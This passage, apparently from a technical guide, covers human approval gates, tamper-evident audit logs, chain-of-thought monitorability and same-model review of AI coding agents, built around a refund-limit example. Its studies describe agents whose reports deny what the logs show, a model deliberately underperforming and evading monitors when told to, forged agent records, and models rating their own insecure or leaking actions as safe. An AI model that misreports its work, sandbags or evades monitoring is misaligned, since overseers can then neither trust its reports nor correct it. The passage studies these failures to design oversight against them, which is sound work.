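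People may also make poor approval decisions because the request gives them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly finds that prompts for single commands, the most common kind in current products, give the least information. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be easier to judge, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

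Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

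The group with its own rules blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than the group that decided every action, by about 20 percentage points. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they then approved most of the requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since the agent asked 31 people in the group about calling the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them agreed. Yan also added people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

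Past approvals are therefore a poor basis for approving new requests automatically. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They advise tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, and to separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. If the finance manager approves ten limit changes in a row, the software should still require approval for the eleventh.

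For R4, the company should send the manager few approval requests, keep them separate from routine permission prompts, and show the effect of each change. A useful request would give the current limit ($100), the proposed limit ($250), who asked for the change, and whether any sample refund that previously needed review would now go through without it. The company could also test the gate as Anthropic did, by occasionally submitting a change the manager should refuse, such as a limit of $2,500 when the task specified $250, and recording whether the manager refuses it.

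## Audit logs: what they record and what they can prove

R5 requires the harness to log every action. Months after the refund limit changes, an auditor may need that log to find out who asked for the change, who approved it and which version of R4 applied, none of which a bare list of tool calls would show.

### What an entry should contain

When the gate lets the release agent deploy the new limit, the company should record at least the following.

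| Field | In the refund change | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Release agent, configuration 12, exact model version | Nobody can tell whether a fault arrived with a model upgrade |
| Authorising person | Finance manager, approval A-31 | The log shows a deployment but nobody who answers for it |
| Action | Deploy the refund service | The other fields describe nothing |
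| Inputs | Commit 4f2a91c, digest 9c1e, limit $250 | A change to $2,500 looks the same as a change to $250 |
| Rule version | R4 version 3 | An auditor may apply a rule that did not exist yet |
| Verdict | Allowed, because the approval matches | Nobody can tell whether the gate ran |
| Result | The service runs the new version | A failed deployment looks like a successful one |
| Time | 14:26 UTC | Nobody can tell whether the approval came first |

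Audit logs can easily leave out an action's inputs. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) points out that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard on agent authorisation include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

The gate writes its verdict before the deployment runs, so the deployment's result needs a separate entry. A shared task number links the two entries. For task T-88, the refund change might produce the following log, shown without the agent and model versions to save space.

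| No. | Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | Harness | Operations manager asked for a limit of $250; planner created the task |
| 2 | 14:05 | Harness | Coder changed the limit from $100 to $250 in commit 4f2a91c |
| 3 | 14:09 | Build server | Run 1884 on commit 4f2a91c: 212 passed, none failed, none skipped |
| 4 | 14:12 | Harness | Reviewer reported no faults in commit 4f2a91c |
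| 5 | 14:13 | Gate | Release agent asked to deploy; referred to finance manager under R4 version 3 |
| 6 | 14:25 | Approval service | Finance manager approved digest 9c1e for this task (approval A-31) |
| 7 | 14:26 | Gate | Release agent asked again; allowed under R4 version 3, approval A-31 |
| 8 | 14:27 | Refund service | Version 9c1e is running; refund limit is $250 |

If the service crashed during the deployment, entry 7 would have no matching entry 8, and the auditor would know where to look first.

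### Who writes the log

An agent's account of its own work is the least reliable kind of log. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders where a planted file could run in place of a module they meant to load. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports on those trials. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although an independent log had recorded 19 executions in one of these three trials.

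A log that the harness writes is better, provided the agent cannot edit it, but it can also have gaps. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found one in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, tool calls were missing from the record for this or a similar reason, and nothing in the saved records indicated that they were missing.

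The researchers noticed only because their sandbox kept a second log, which recorded the traffic between harness and model and the programs that ran. To test how well comparing the two logs would catch deliberate changes, they copied 66 records and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy. The comparison caught 64 of the 66 changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed the rules for the comparison before any of these records existed.

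Reading a single log carefully is a poor substitute. On another set of 115 altered records, one model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. A second model flagged 85 percent of the altered records but 42 percent of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. Dai and colleagues had refined the changes until a strong model could not detect them, so cruder forgeries may be easier to spot.

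They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model assessed each framework from its source code. A second model gave the same result for 15 and partial credit to the other. A company that wants an independent log will therefore probably have to set one up itself.

The log of the service that receives an action is often a good second record. Zhao illustrates this with an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's name, and the mail gateway's log confirms delivery. But the log of the authorisation server, which issues the permissions that the firm's policy requires, shows no permission for that email. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim.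 To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email in the gateway's log with a permission. If the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, the auditor should call the email undecidable and name the missing record.

The refund company can compare the gate's log with the refund service's list of deployments in the same way. A deployment that appears only in the gate's log probably failed. It is more serious if a deployment appears only in the service's list, because it reached the service without passing the gate. The comparison catches honest mistakes even if the company keeps both records, but an administrator who can edit both could make them match.

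### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short digest. The chain starts with a fixed value, `h_0`. For each new entry `e_i`, the software joins the previous digest to the text of the entry, computes the digest of the whole, and stores it next to the entry:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

`H` is the hash function and `||` means "joined to". Each digest depends on every entry before it. To check the log, someone starts from `h_0`, recalculates each digest, and compares it with the stored one.

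Suppose a fault in the gate lets the release agent deploy a limit of $2,500, although the finance manager approved only $250. Someone later edits the log so that the manager seems to have approved $2,500. The digests below are invented and have four characters each instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 digest.

| Entry | Original text | Original digest | Digest after the edit to `e_2` |
|---|---|---|---|
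| `e_1` | Coder set the limit to $2,500 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| `e_2` | Manager approved $250 | 8c27 | 61b0 |
| `e_3` | Release agent deployed $2,500 | d95e | 0f4d |

If the forger changes only the text of `e_2`, the checker computes the digest 61b0, which doesn't match the stored digest, 8c27. If the forger also replaces that stored digest, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because the checker now computes 0f4d for entry 3 and the stored digest is d95e. To pass the check, a forger who changes one entry has to replace every digest from that entry to the end of the log.

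Anyone who can write to the whole log can do that easily, since the formula is public and a computer can apply it to thousands of entries in moments. Once the forger has also replaced d95e with 0f4d, the false log passes every check. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with such a log, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is also valid. If the forger removes `e_3`, the remaining two entries look like a shorter log.

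The company can guard against both by sending the last digest and the number of entries to someone the forger does not control, such as an outside auditor. If the log later ends in 0f4d instead of d95e, the auditor can tell that someone has changed it. Nobody can recover the original entry from its digest, so the company also needs a protected backup.

The holder of the digest has to be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company itself runs an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes, others still have to trust the company. A dishonest company could also show one version of its log to an auditor and another to a customer. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording agent sessions, counters this by having several independent witnesses sign each new state of the log before anyone accepts it.

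### Signatures and outside timestamps

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed the content and that nobody has changed the content since. The finance manager's signature on entry 6 would stop the release agent from inventing an approval, unless the agent could also use the manager's private key.

A timestamping service receives a digest, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the log. Its signature proves that the digest existed by that time. If the company has its log timestamped every evening, nobody can write an approval on Friday and pass it off as part of Tuesday's log.

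*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) combines these methods in a proxy, a program that sits between agents and the services they call. The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A person or organisation signs a "mandate", a file that sets which tools an agent may use, with which arguments, for how long and on whose behalf. Each permission also sets whether the call runs automatically, needs a person's confirmation or is forbidden. For example, the finance manager could sign a mandate that makes the release agent's refund deployments wait for confirmation.

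For every call, including those it refuses, the proxy writes a record:

```
r_i = (t_i, c_i, M_i, δ_i, π_i, h_i)
```

Each record contains the time (`t_i`), the call (`c_i`), a reference to the mandates that applied (`M_i`), the verdict (`δ_i`), the outcome of each test behind the verdict (`π_i`), and the chain digest (`h_i`). At intervals, the proxy computes one digest over a batch of records and gets an outside timestamp for it. If the manager approves an action after it has happened, the proxy adds a new record and leaves the old one unchanged.

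Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator could suppress records before the next timestamp, which could be up to an hour away if timestamps are hourly. The log covers all calls to the connected tools because those tools accept connections only from the proxy, but an agent with a shell could still act without going through the proxy. Mandato is still under construction. Racioppi plans to measure what share of calls reach the log when parts of the system fail, but has no results yet.

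*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, which issues a signed receipt for each decision. In the paper's example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its access token permits the launch, but version 3 of the owner's policy calls for a review. AgentBound applies the stricter verdict, so the receipt records "review" and that a human must approve the launch. It also identifies the token and policy version used to make the decision.

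The agent signs the receipt first, and the AgentBound service then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor who has the receipt and the old policies can rerun the decision and check whether the same inputs produce the same verdict. In the refund example, this would reveal whether the gate had applied version 2 of R4 by mistake.

The two signatures may not be independent, because one company can hold both keys. Neither signature comes from the advertising platform, so the receipt proves what AgentBound decided but not whether the campaign started. Kaul and colleagues assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that every receipt reaches a protected log. They have published a plan for testing the system but no results.

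### Five properties of a log

Whether to trust a log depends on five separate properties, and cryptography supports them to very different degrees. A log that people call "tamper-proof" may therefore still be untrustworthy.

| Property | Meaning | What cryptography can do | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | The entries are as they were when written | Reveal changes, if an outsider holds a digest | A backup to restore the original |
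| Complete | Every relevant event has an entry | Reveal the removal of recorded entries, if an outsider holds a digest and a count | A second log, to find events nobody recorded |
| Attributable | Each entry leads to an agent and a responsible person | Link an entry to a key | A separate key for each party, and a record of who holds it |
| True | The entries match what happened | Nothing | Evidence from another writer |
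| Understandable | A reader can work out what happened and why | Nothing | Clear fields and old versions of the rules |

Dai and colleagues showed that an unaltered log can still be false. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

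The designers of such systems often acknowledge that an unaltered log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains with digests on a public blockchain, lists completeness as a non-goal. Numbering the entries can reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, separate recorders watch channels such as tool calls and messages between agents, and number the entries on each channel. If entry 46 follows entry 44, entry 45 is missing. However, an action on a channel that no recorder watches leaves no gap in the numbering.

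A log can be easy to understand but impossible to check. The three models in the study by Dai and colleagues correctly named the fault that a coding agent had worked on in 74 to 91 percent of runs when they had the harness's record, compared with at most 17 percent when they had only the final code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own word. If the refund company has a model summarise its logs, the summary should name the writer of each entry it relies on.

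### Lost entries and long logs

A log can lose entries without any tampering. Jing's system recorded every step when the tests ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66 percent of entries when two processes wrote to the log at once, 21.93 percent with four and 31.32 percent with eight. The tests also produced 12 torn lines, entries that reached the file damaged. The software that read the log skipped malformed lines without warning, so a separate check has to count them.

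Jing fixed the loss with a file lock, which makes each writer wait its turn, and by forcing each entry onto the disk before the next one. No entries disappeared in five repetitions with one, two, four and eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. The exact rates apply to one Windows machine, but any company whose agents all append to one file should test for lost entries. The R4 check in the previous section blocks a deployment if it cannot save its decision, but it does not help if the save appears to work and the entry then vanishes.

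A hash chain needs the lock as well. If two writers both start from `h_2`, each produces its own `h_3` and the chain splits.

Logs also become slower to search as they grow. In a log of 50,000 lines, Jing's original system took 164 milliseconds to find a new entry and 676 milliseconds to find the oldest. Reading from the end of the file cut the time to 0.83 milliseconds for a new entry, but only to 228 milliseconds for the oldest. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 entries within a month or two. This matters for R4 because the gate has to look up an approval before each refund deployment.

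People's time limits log review more than computing power does. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had a median of 59 actions each, so nobody at the refund company will read everything its agents do. The company could instead have software pick out the entries that need a person's attention, such as refusals, overrides, changes to the refund files, and deployments that appear in only one of two logs.

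### Following an action across systems

One refund deployment may leave log entries in the harness, the gate, the approval service and the refund service. To connect these entries, the auditor needs an identifier that all four record. Duraphe wrote in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026) that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

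The criticism is out of date on tracing. The MCP release of 28 July 2026 standardized the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now follow a tool call from the application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next. The same release deprecated MCP's own logging feature in favor of writing to a program's error output or using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

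A trace is not an audit record, however. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change covers how systems pass the identifiers along, but does not require anyone to record an approval, a rule version or a verdict. The protocol's March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails among the problems companies were running into. Its August roadmap reports progress mostly on authorisation and does not include audit trails in its five new priorities.

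OpenTelemetry does not fill the gap yet either. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common field names for agents, but its status is still "Development", so the names may change. According to TinyFish, a company newsletter, the fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. The refund company would have to add its own fields for the finance manager, the version of R4 and the verdict, and make sure the approval service records the same trace identifier as the harness.

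### Privacy

The inputs that make a log useful may include customers' names, messages and bank details. If the harness copies them all into the log, the company has a second store of sensitive data, which more people can probably read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the name of the model that responded, but makes recording the messages sent to the model opt-in.

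Mandato can store a digest of a sensitive argument instead of its value. In a dispute, the company reveals the value, and the auditor checks that it gives the same digest. In Zhao's email example, the auditor compares the digest of an attachment in two logs without reading the attachment. A plain digest gives little protection to values from a short list. For example, anyone could compute the digests of every refund amount from $1 to $1,000 and look for a match. To prevent this, the software should add a secret random value to each value before computing its digest.

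A hash chain also makes personal data harder to delete, since removing text from an entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate store and only a digest of it in the chain. After the company deletes the data, the chain still passes its checks, but an auditor can no longer see what data the digest represented. The change to the refund limit involves no customer data, so the company can log it in full.

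### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. This reasoning can reveal things that no other record contains. The coder's tool calls would show only which lines it changed, but if its reasoning includes "the limit applies to each item", an auditor can see the misreading that the coder's own tests missed.

An agent's recorded reasoning, like its reports, is generated text and may not reflect what caused the action, so the log should label it as model output.

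The reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from what it writes. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text.

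OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a drop in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests, so the problem is not limited to models told to hide something.

Although Astra's reasoning is less revealing, OpenAI says the model is better aligned than its predecessor, and in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, the less revealing reasoning could also have lowered the count.

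Future designs may leave less reasoning to read. Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs parts of the model repeatedly before it produces text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

As with confessions, an admission in the reasoning is a lead to check against other records, and the lack of one proves little, particularly with a model like Astra. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond the chain of thought. For the refund company, the tool calls, the approval and the refund service's own record should be enough to reconstruct the change even if someone deletes all the reasoning.

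## When the same model writes, follows and checks the rules

Suppose the refund company has one model draft rules R1 to R5, then uses the same model as the coder that works under them and the reviewer that judges the result. Even if the agents have separate instructions, contexts and permissions, and every file and log is in order, four things can still go wrong.

| Problem | In the refund example | Needs bad intent? |
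|---|---|---|
| Omission | The drafted R4 covers changes to the limit but not exceptions for particular customers | No |
| Shared misreading | R4 requires "human approval", and the drafter, coder and reviewer all count the original request as that approval | No |
| Leniency | The session that wrote an unsafe change rates it as safe, though a fresh session would have flagged it | No |
| Evasion | The coder deliberately hides an exception in the code and leaves it out of its report | Yes |

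Even if the company could prove that its model had no hidden aims, it would still face omission, shared misreading and leniency.

### Rules that a model drafts

If R4 does not mention exceptions, the coder can add one for long-standing customers without breaking any rule. The reviewer compares the change with R4 and correctly reports no violation. A better reviewer would not help, because the fault is in R4 itself.

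The closest measurements are of skills, packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and templates, that an agent loads for a type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and software. The average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent with human-curated skills.

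For three of those combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills before solving the task. It scored lower than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Code with Opus 4.7, 11.3 for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points for the same three combinations.

Li and colleagues traced the losses to three causes. Some agents never found the files they had written, writing the files took effort away from the task, and some files contained errors stated with confidence. Only the last is a fault in the instructions, so the drop in scores overstates how bad the text was. The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

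Models can write much better instructions than these. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that improves skills automatically. With its skills, agents reached a pass rate of 60.7 percent on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4 percent with human-curated skills, 45.5 percent with no skills and 42.9 percent with skills they had written in one go. This fits a suggestion in *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment tasks, that self-written skills may be more useful if they are kept, tested and corrected.

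But testing improves only what the test measures. An agent that raises the refund limit without asking anyone has still completed its task, so a score based on completed tasks would not reveal that R4 was missing. Rules without R4 might even score higher, since waiting for a person can leave a task unfinished.

R2 gives a human control over the rules, which at least stops the coder from relaxing R4 once R4 gets in the way. R2 is less reliable at catching omissions, because a person reading the draft sees only what the model included. To look for omissions, the finance manager could list the outcomes to prevent before reading the draft. For example, "a larger refund goes out without review" could happen through a higher limit, a customer exception or a disabled check, and the manager can then ask which rule stops each of them.

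### How often both checks fail

Suppose the coder and the reviewer each miss 10 percent of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If they tend to miss the same violations, the figure is higher:

```
P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))
```

Here `p` and `q` are the two miss rates, and `r` is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if the two agents' misses are independent, and 1 if both miss exactly the same cases. The first term is the result for independent checks, and the second is the amount correlated errors add. With both miss rates at 0.1, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09`r`.

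| Correlation | Both miss | Share of the coder's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, 55 of every 1,000 violations get past both agents, though the company may have expected only 10. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because each still misses exactly 10 percent.

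The correlation probably differs between kinds of violation. If the coder overlooks one line in a long file, the same model may well catch it on a second reading. But if the drafter, coder and reviewer all treat the operations manager's original request as the approval that R4 requires, the reviewer will probably approve every such case.

### What another model family buys

The company could use another developer's model as the reviewer. This usually lowers the correlation, but not to zero.

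*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, the same measure was 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

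After the researchers allowed for other features such as accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on their wrong answers by only 2 percentage points more on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even if they came from different developers. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

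Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how such similarity affects a judge by having models mark each other's answers without access to the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent. All the judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

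Newer studies confirm that different models share errors, but disagree about how much the family matters:

- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. On its main data, errors correlated at about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.
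- *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) used models to classify texts. In one task, the greatest overlap in errors was between runs of the same model with different prompts. RoBERTa, an older kind of text classifier, had much less overlap with the language models.

The results on text classification suggest that renaming a session "reviewer" and giving it a new prompt does little to stop it from making the same errors as the coder. They also suggest that a check that works differently may add more than another language model would.

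Some very high correlations between models' errors are partly a result of how researchers calculate them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered every question with 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, because the same outcomes would determine both sets of errors.

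Errors can also look more varied than they are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined faulty programs from several models and found that many had the same underlying fault, even when they failed on different inputs. Two reviewers may likewise raise different complaints about a change but miss the same important exception.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the study closest to the reviewer's job. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. In the main comparison, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with these miss rates would both have missed about 54. Solving the formula above for `r` gives about 0.31.

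The two reviews together found 85 errors, while two reviews by the original model found 64. But GPT-5.4 found 64 on its own, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Of the 145 errors that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than reviews by the original model in a fresh session.

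Song worked alone and used a program to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The original model's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best run. In 136 cases, reviewers from other developers also appeared to claim that a tool or feature did not exist, possibly because their training data did not include it.

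### How a model judges its own work

A model can judge the same action differently depending on whether the action appears as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline, the model judged an action presented in the user's message, in a fresh context. In the other two formats, the action was the model's own output, and the model judged it in the same reply or in its next turn.

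In one test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers measured the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ratings score 0.5.

When rating pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch, the model ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a fresh context (AUROC 0.99), 8 in 100 when the patch was in its own previous turn (0.92), and 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply (0.89). Ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones, so the company could not fully solve the problem by requiring a higher rating.

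These AUROC values appear to come from one example, in which GPT-5 rated its own patches, rather than an average over the ten models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias occurred in all ten models, though not in every setting.

The bias could be large when the action was dangerous. Khullar and colleagues got models to write insecure patches by adding code comments that posed as instructions from the maintainers. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulation with company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. More reasoning before the verdict did not consistently reduce the bias.

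The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written a patch did not cause the bias. In a fresh context, average scores typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author.

Two later studies of such labels had different results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had ten models rate sets of story elements on a seven-point scale. Average ratings were 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when the sets were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled as the selection of "another language model", whoever had made the selection. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put judges' own model names on plans for cyber defence and found an average shift of 0.0 across 108 cases. Labels may matter more for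 questions of taste, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this. The company can avoid the question by leaving the author's name out of the review.

A fresh context is an easy remedy for leniency, and a reviewer that runs as a subagent already starts with a fresh context. It is still the same model, though, and reads ambiguous rules the same way, so shared misreadings remain. In Song's data, a fresh session did not find significantly more planted errors than the session that had produced the work. However, separate sessions had inserted those errors, so neither reviewer was judging its own mistakes. A second review in the original session did significantly worse than the review in the fresh session.

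Self-preference is a related effect, in which a judge favours its own answer over another model's. Much of it may come from uncertainty rather than favouritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is better. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and found that judges often chose that answer too. On average, this uncertainty explained 89.6 percent of the self-preference in the earlier studies they reproduced, although some bias remained.

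This does not explain self-attribution bias, because Khullar and colleagues compared verdicts on the same action. It also does not make the reviewer safer in difficult cases. If the coder gets a refund rule wrong because the rule is hard for that model, an uncertain reviewer on the same model can let the mistake through even if it does not favour the coder's work.

In coding work, the choice of judge seems to matter mainly when the results are close. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 compare the work of agents running on these two models. In 18 percent of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent running on its own model, and in 5 percent, each preferred the other agent. On average, both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent.

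### When same-model review is still useful

A reviewer on the same model can still catch many mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 draft solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then received the problem and the draft and wrote a final program without running any code. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests.

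| Writer | No review | Review by the same model | Review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 programs and broke 6, but when it reviewed Claude's, it repaired 3 and broke 13. Review by the other model improved GPT-5.5's drafts but made Claude's worse, and Claude, the stronger writer, gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts either. Having GPT-5.5 review its own drafts also cost less than having Claude review them, at a total of $0.31 per task rather than $0.44.

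The problems came from programming contests, which state precisely what a program must do, so the results are better evidence about coding errors than about ambiguous rules. Song found a similar advantage for code, where no reviewer from another developer scored higher than a fresh session of the original model. But for tutorials, every reviewer from another developer scored higher than the fresh session.

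In the refund company, R1 reduces the risk from a bad review because the reviewer can only object to the code, not rewrite it. The coder may still follow poor advice. The company could reasonably use same-model review to catch slips before a person or a gate sees the change. The log should record which model did the review, so that nobody later counts it as an independent approval.

### Fixed checks and settled examples

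A program such as `check_R4` applies the same test no matter who wrote the change, so leniency does not affect it. But it can still contain a misreading of the rule. If the same model writes the program and counts the original request as human approval, the check will make that mistake every time.

Having the model write the check twice and comparing the results gives limited protection. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) studied models that turn programming tasks into formal specifications, which are statements precise enough for a computer to check. On one set of tasks, two wrong specifications had the same wrong meaning 25.2 percent of the time when they were in the same formal language and 21.9 percent when they were in different ones. On another set, the figures were 10.1 and 5.7 percent. Agreement between two versions is some evidence that they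 are right, but the model can make the same mistake in both languages.

A person can supply a reading that does not come from the model. Before any agent sees R4, the finance manager could decide a few cases in writing:

- The operations manager's request does not count as approval.
- An exception for one group of customers needs approval.
- Three items of $240 in a single refund count as $720.

The company can use these decisions to test both the rule and the program. It can also ask several models to apply R4 to the same cases. If they disagree with each other, the wording is unclear. If they all disagree with the manager, the company has found a shared misreading before it affects any refunds.

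### Measuring the reviewer with planted violations

The company can estimate how much its reviewer misses by giving it changes that contain known violations, such as an exception in a new file, a report that cites an old test run, or an edit to the rules file. Each planted change must be blocked from deployment in case the reviewer passes it. The company should also include harmless changes, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every violation.

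Small tests give very uncertain results. If the reviewer misses 2 of 20 violations, the estimated miss rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 percent. With 10 misses in 100, it runs from about 5 to 18 percent.

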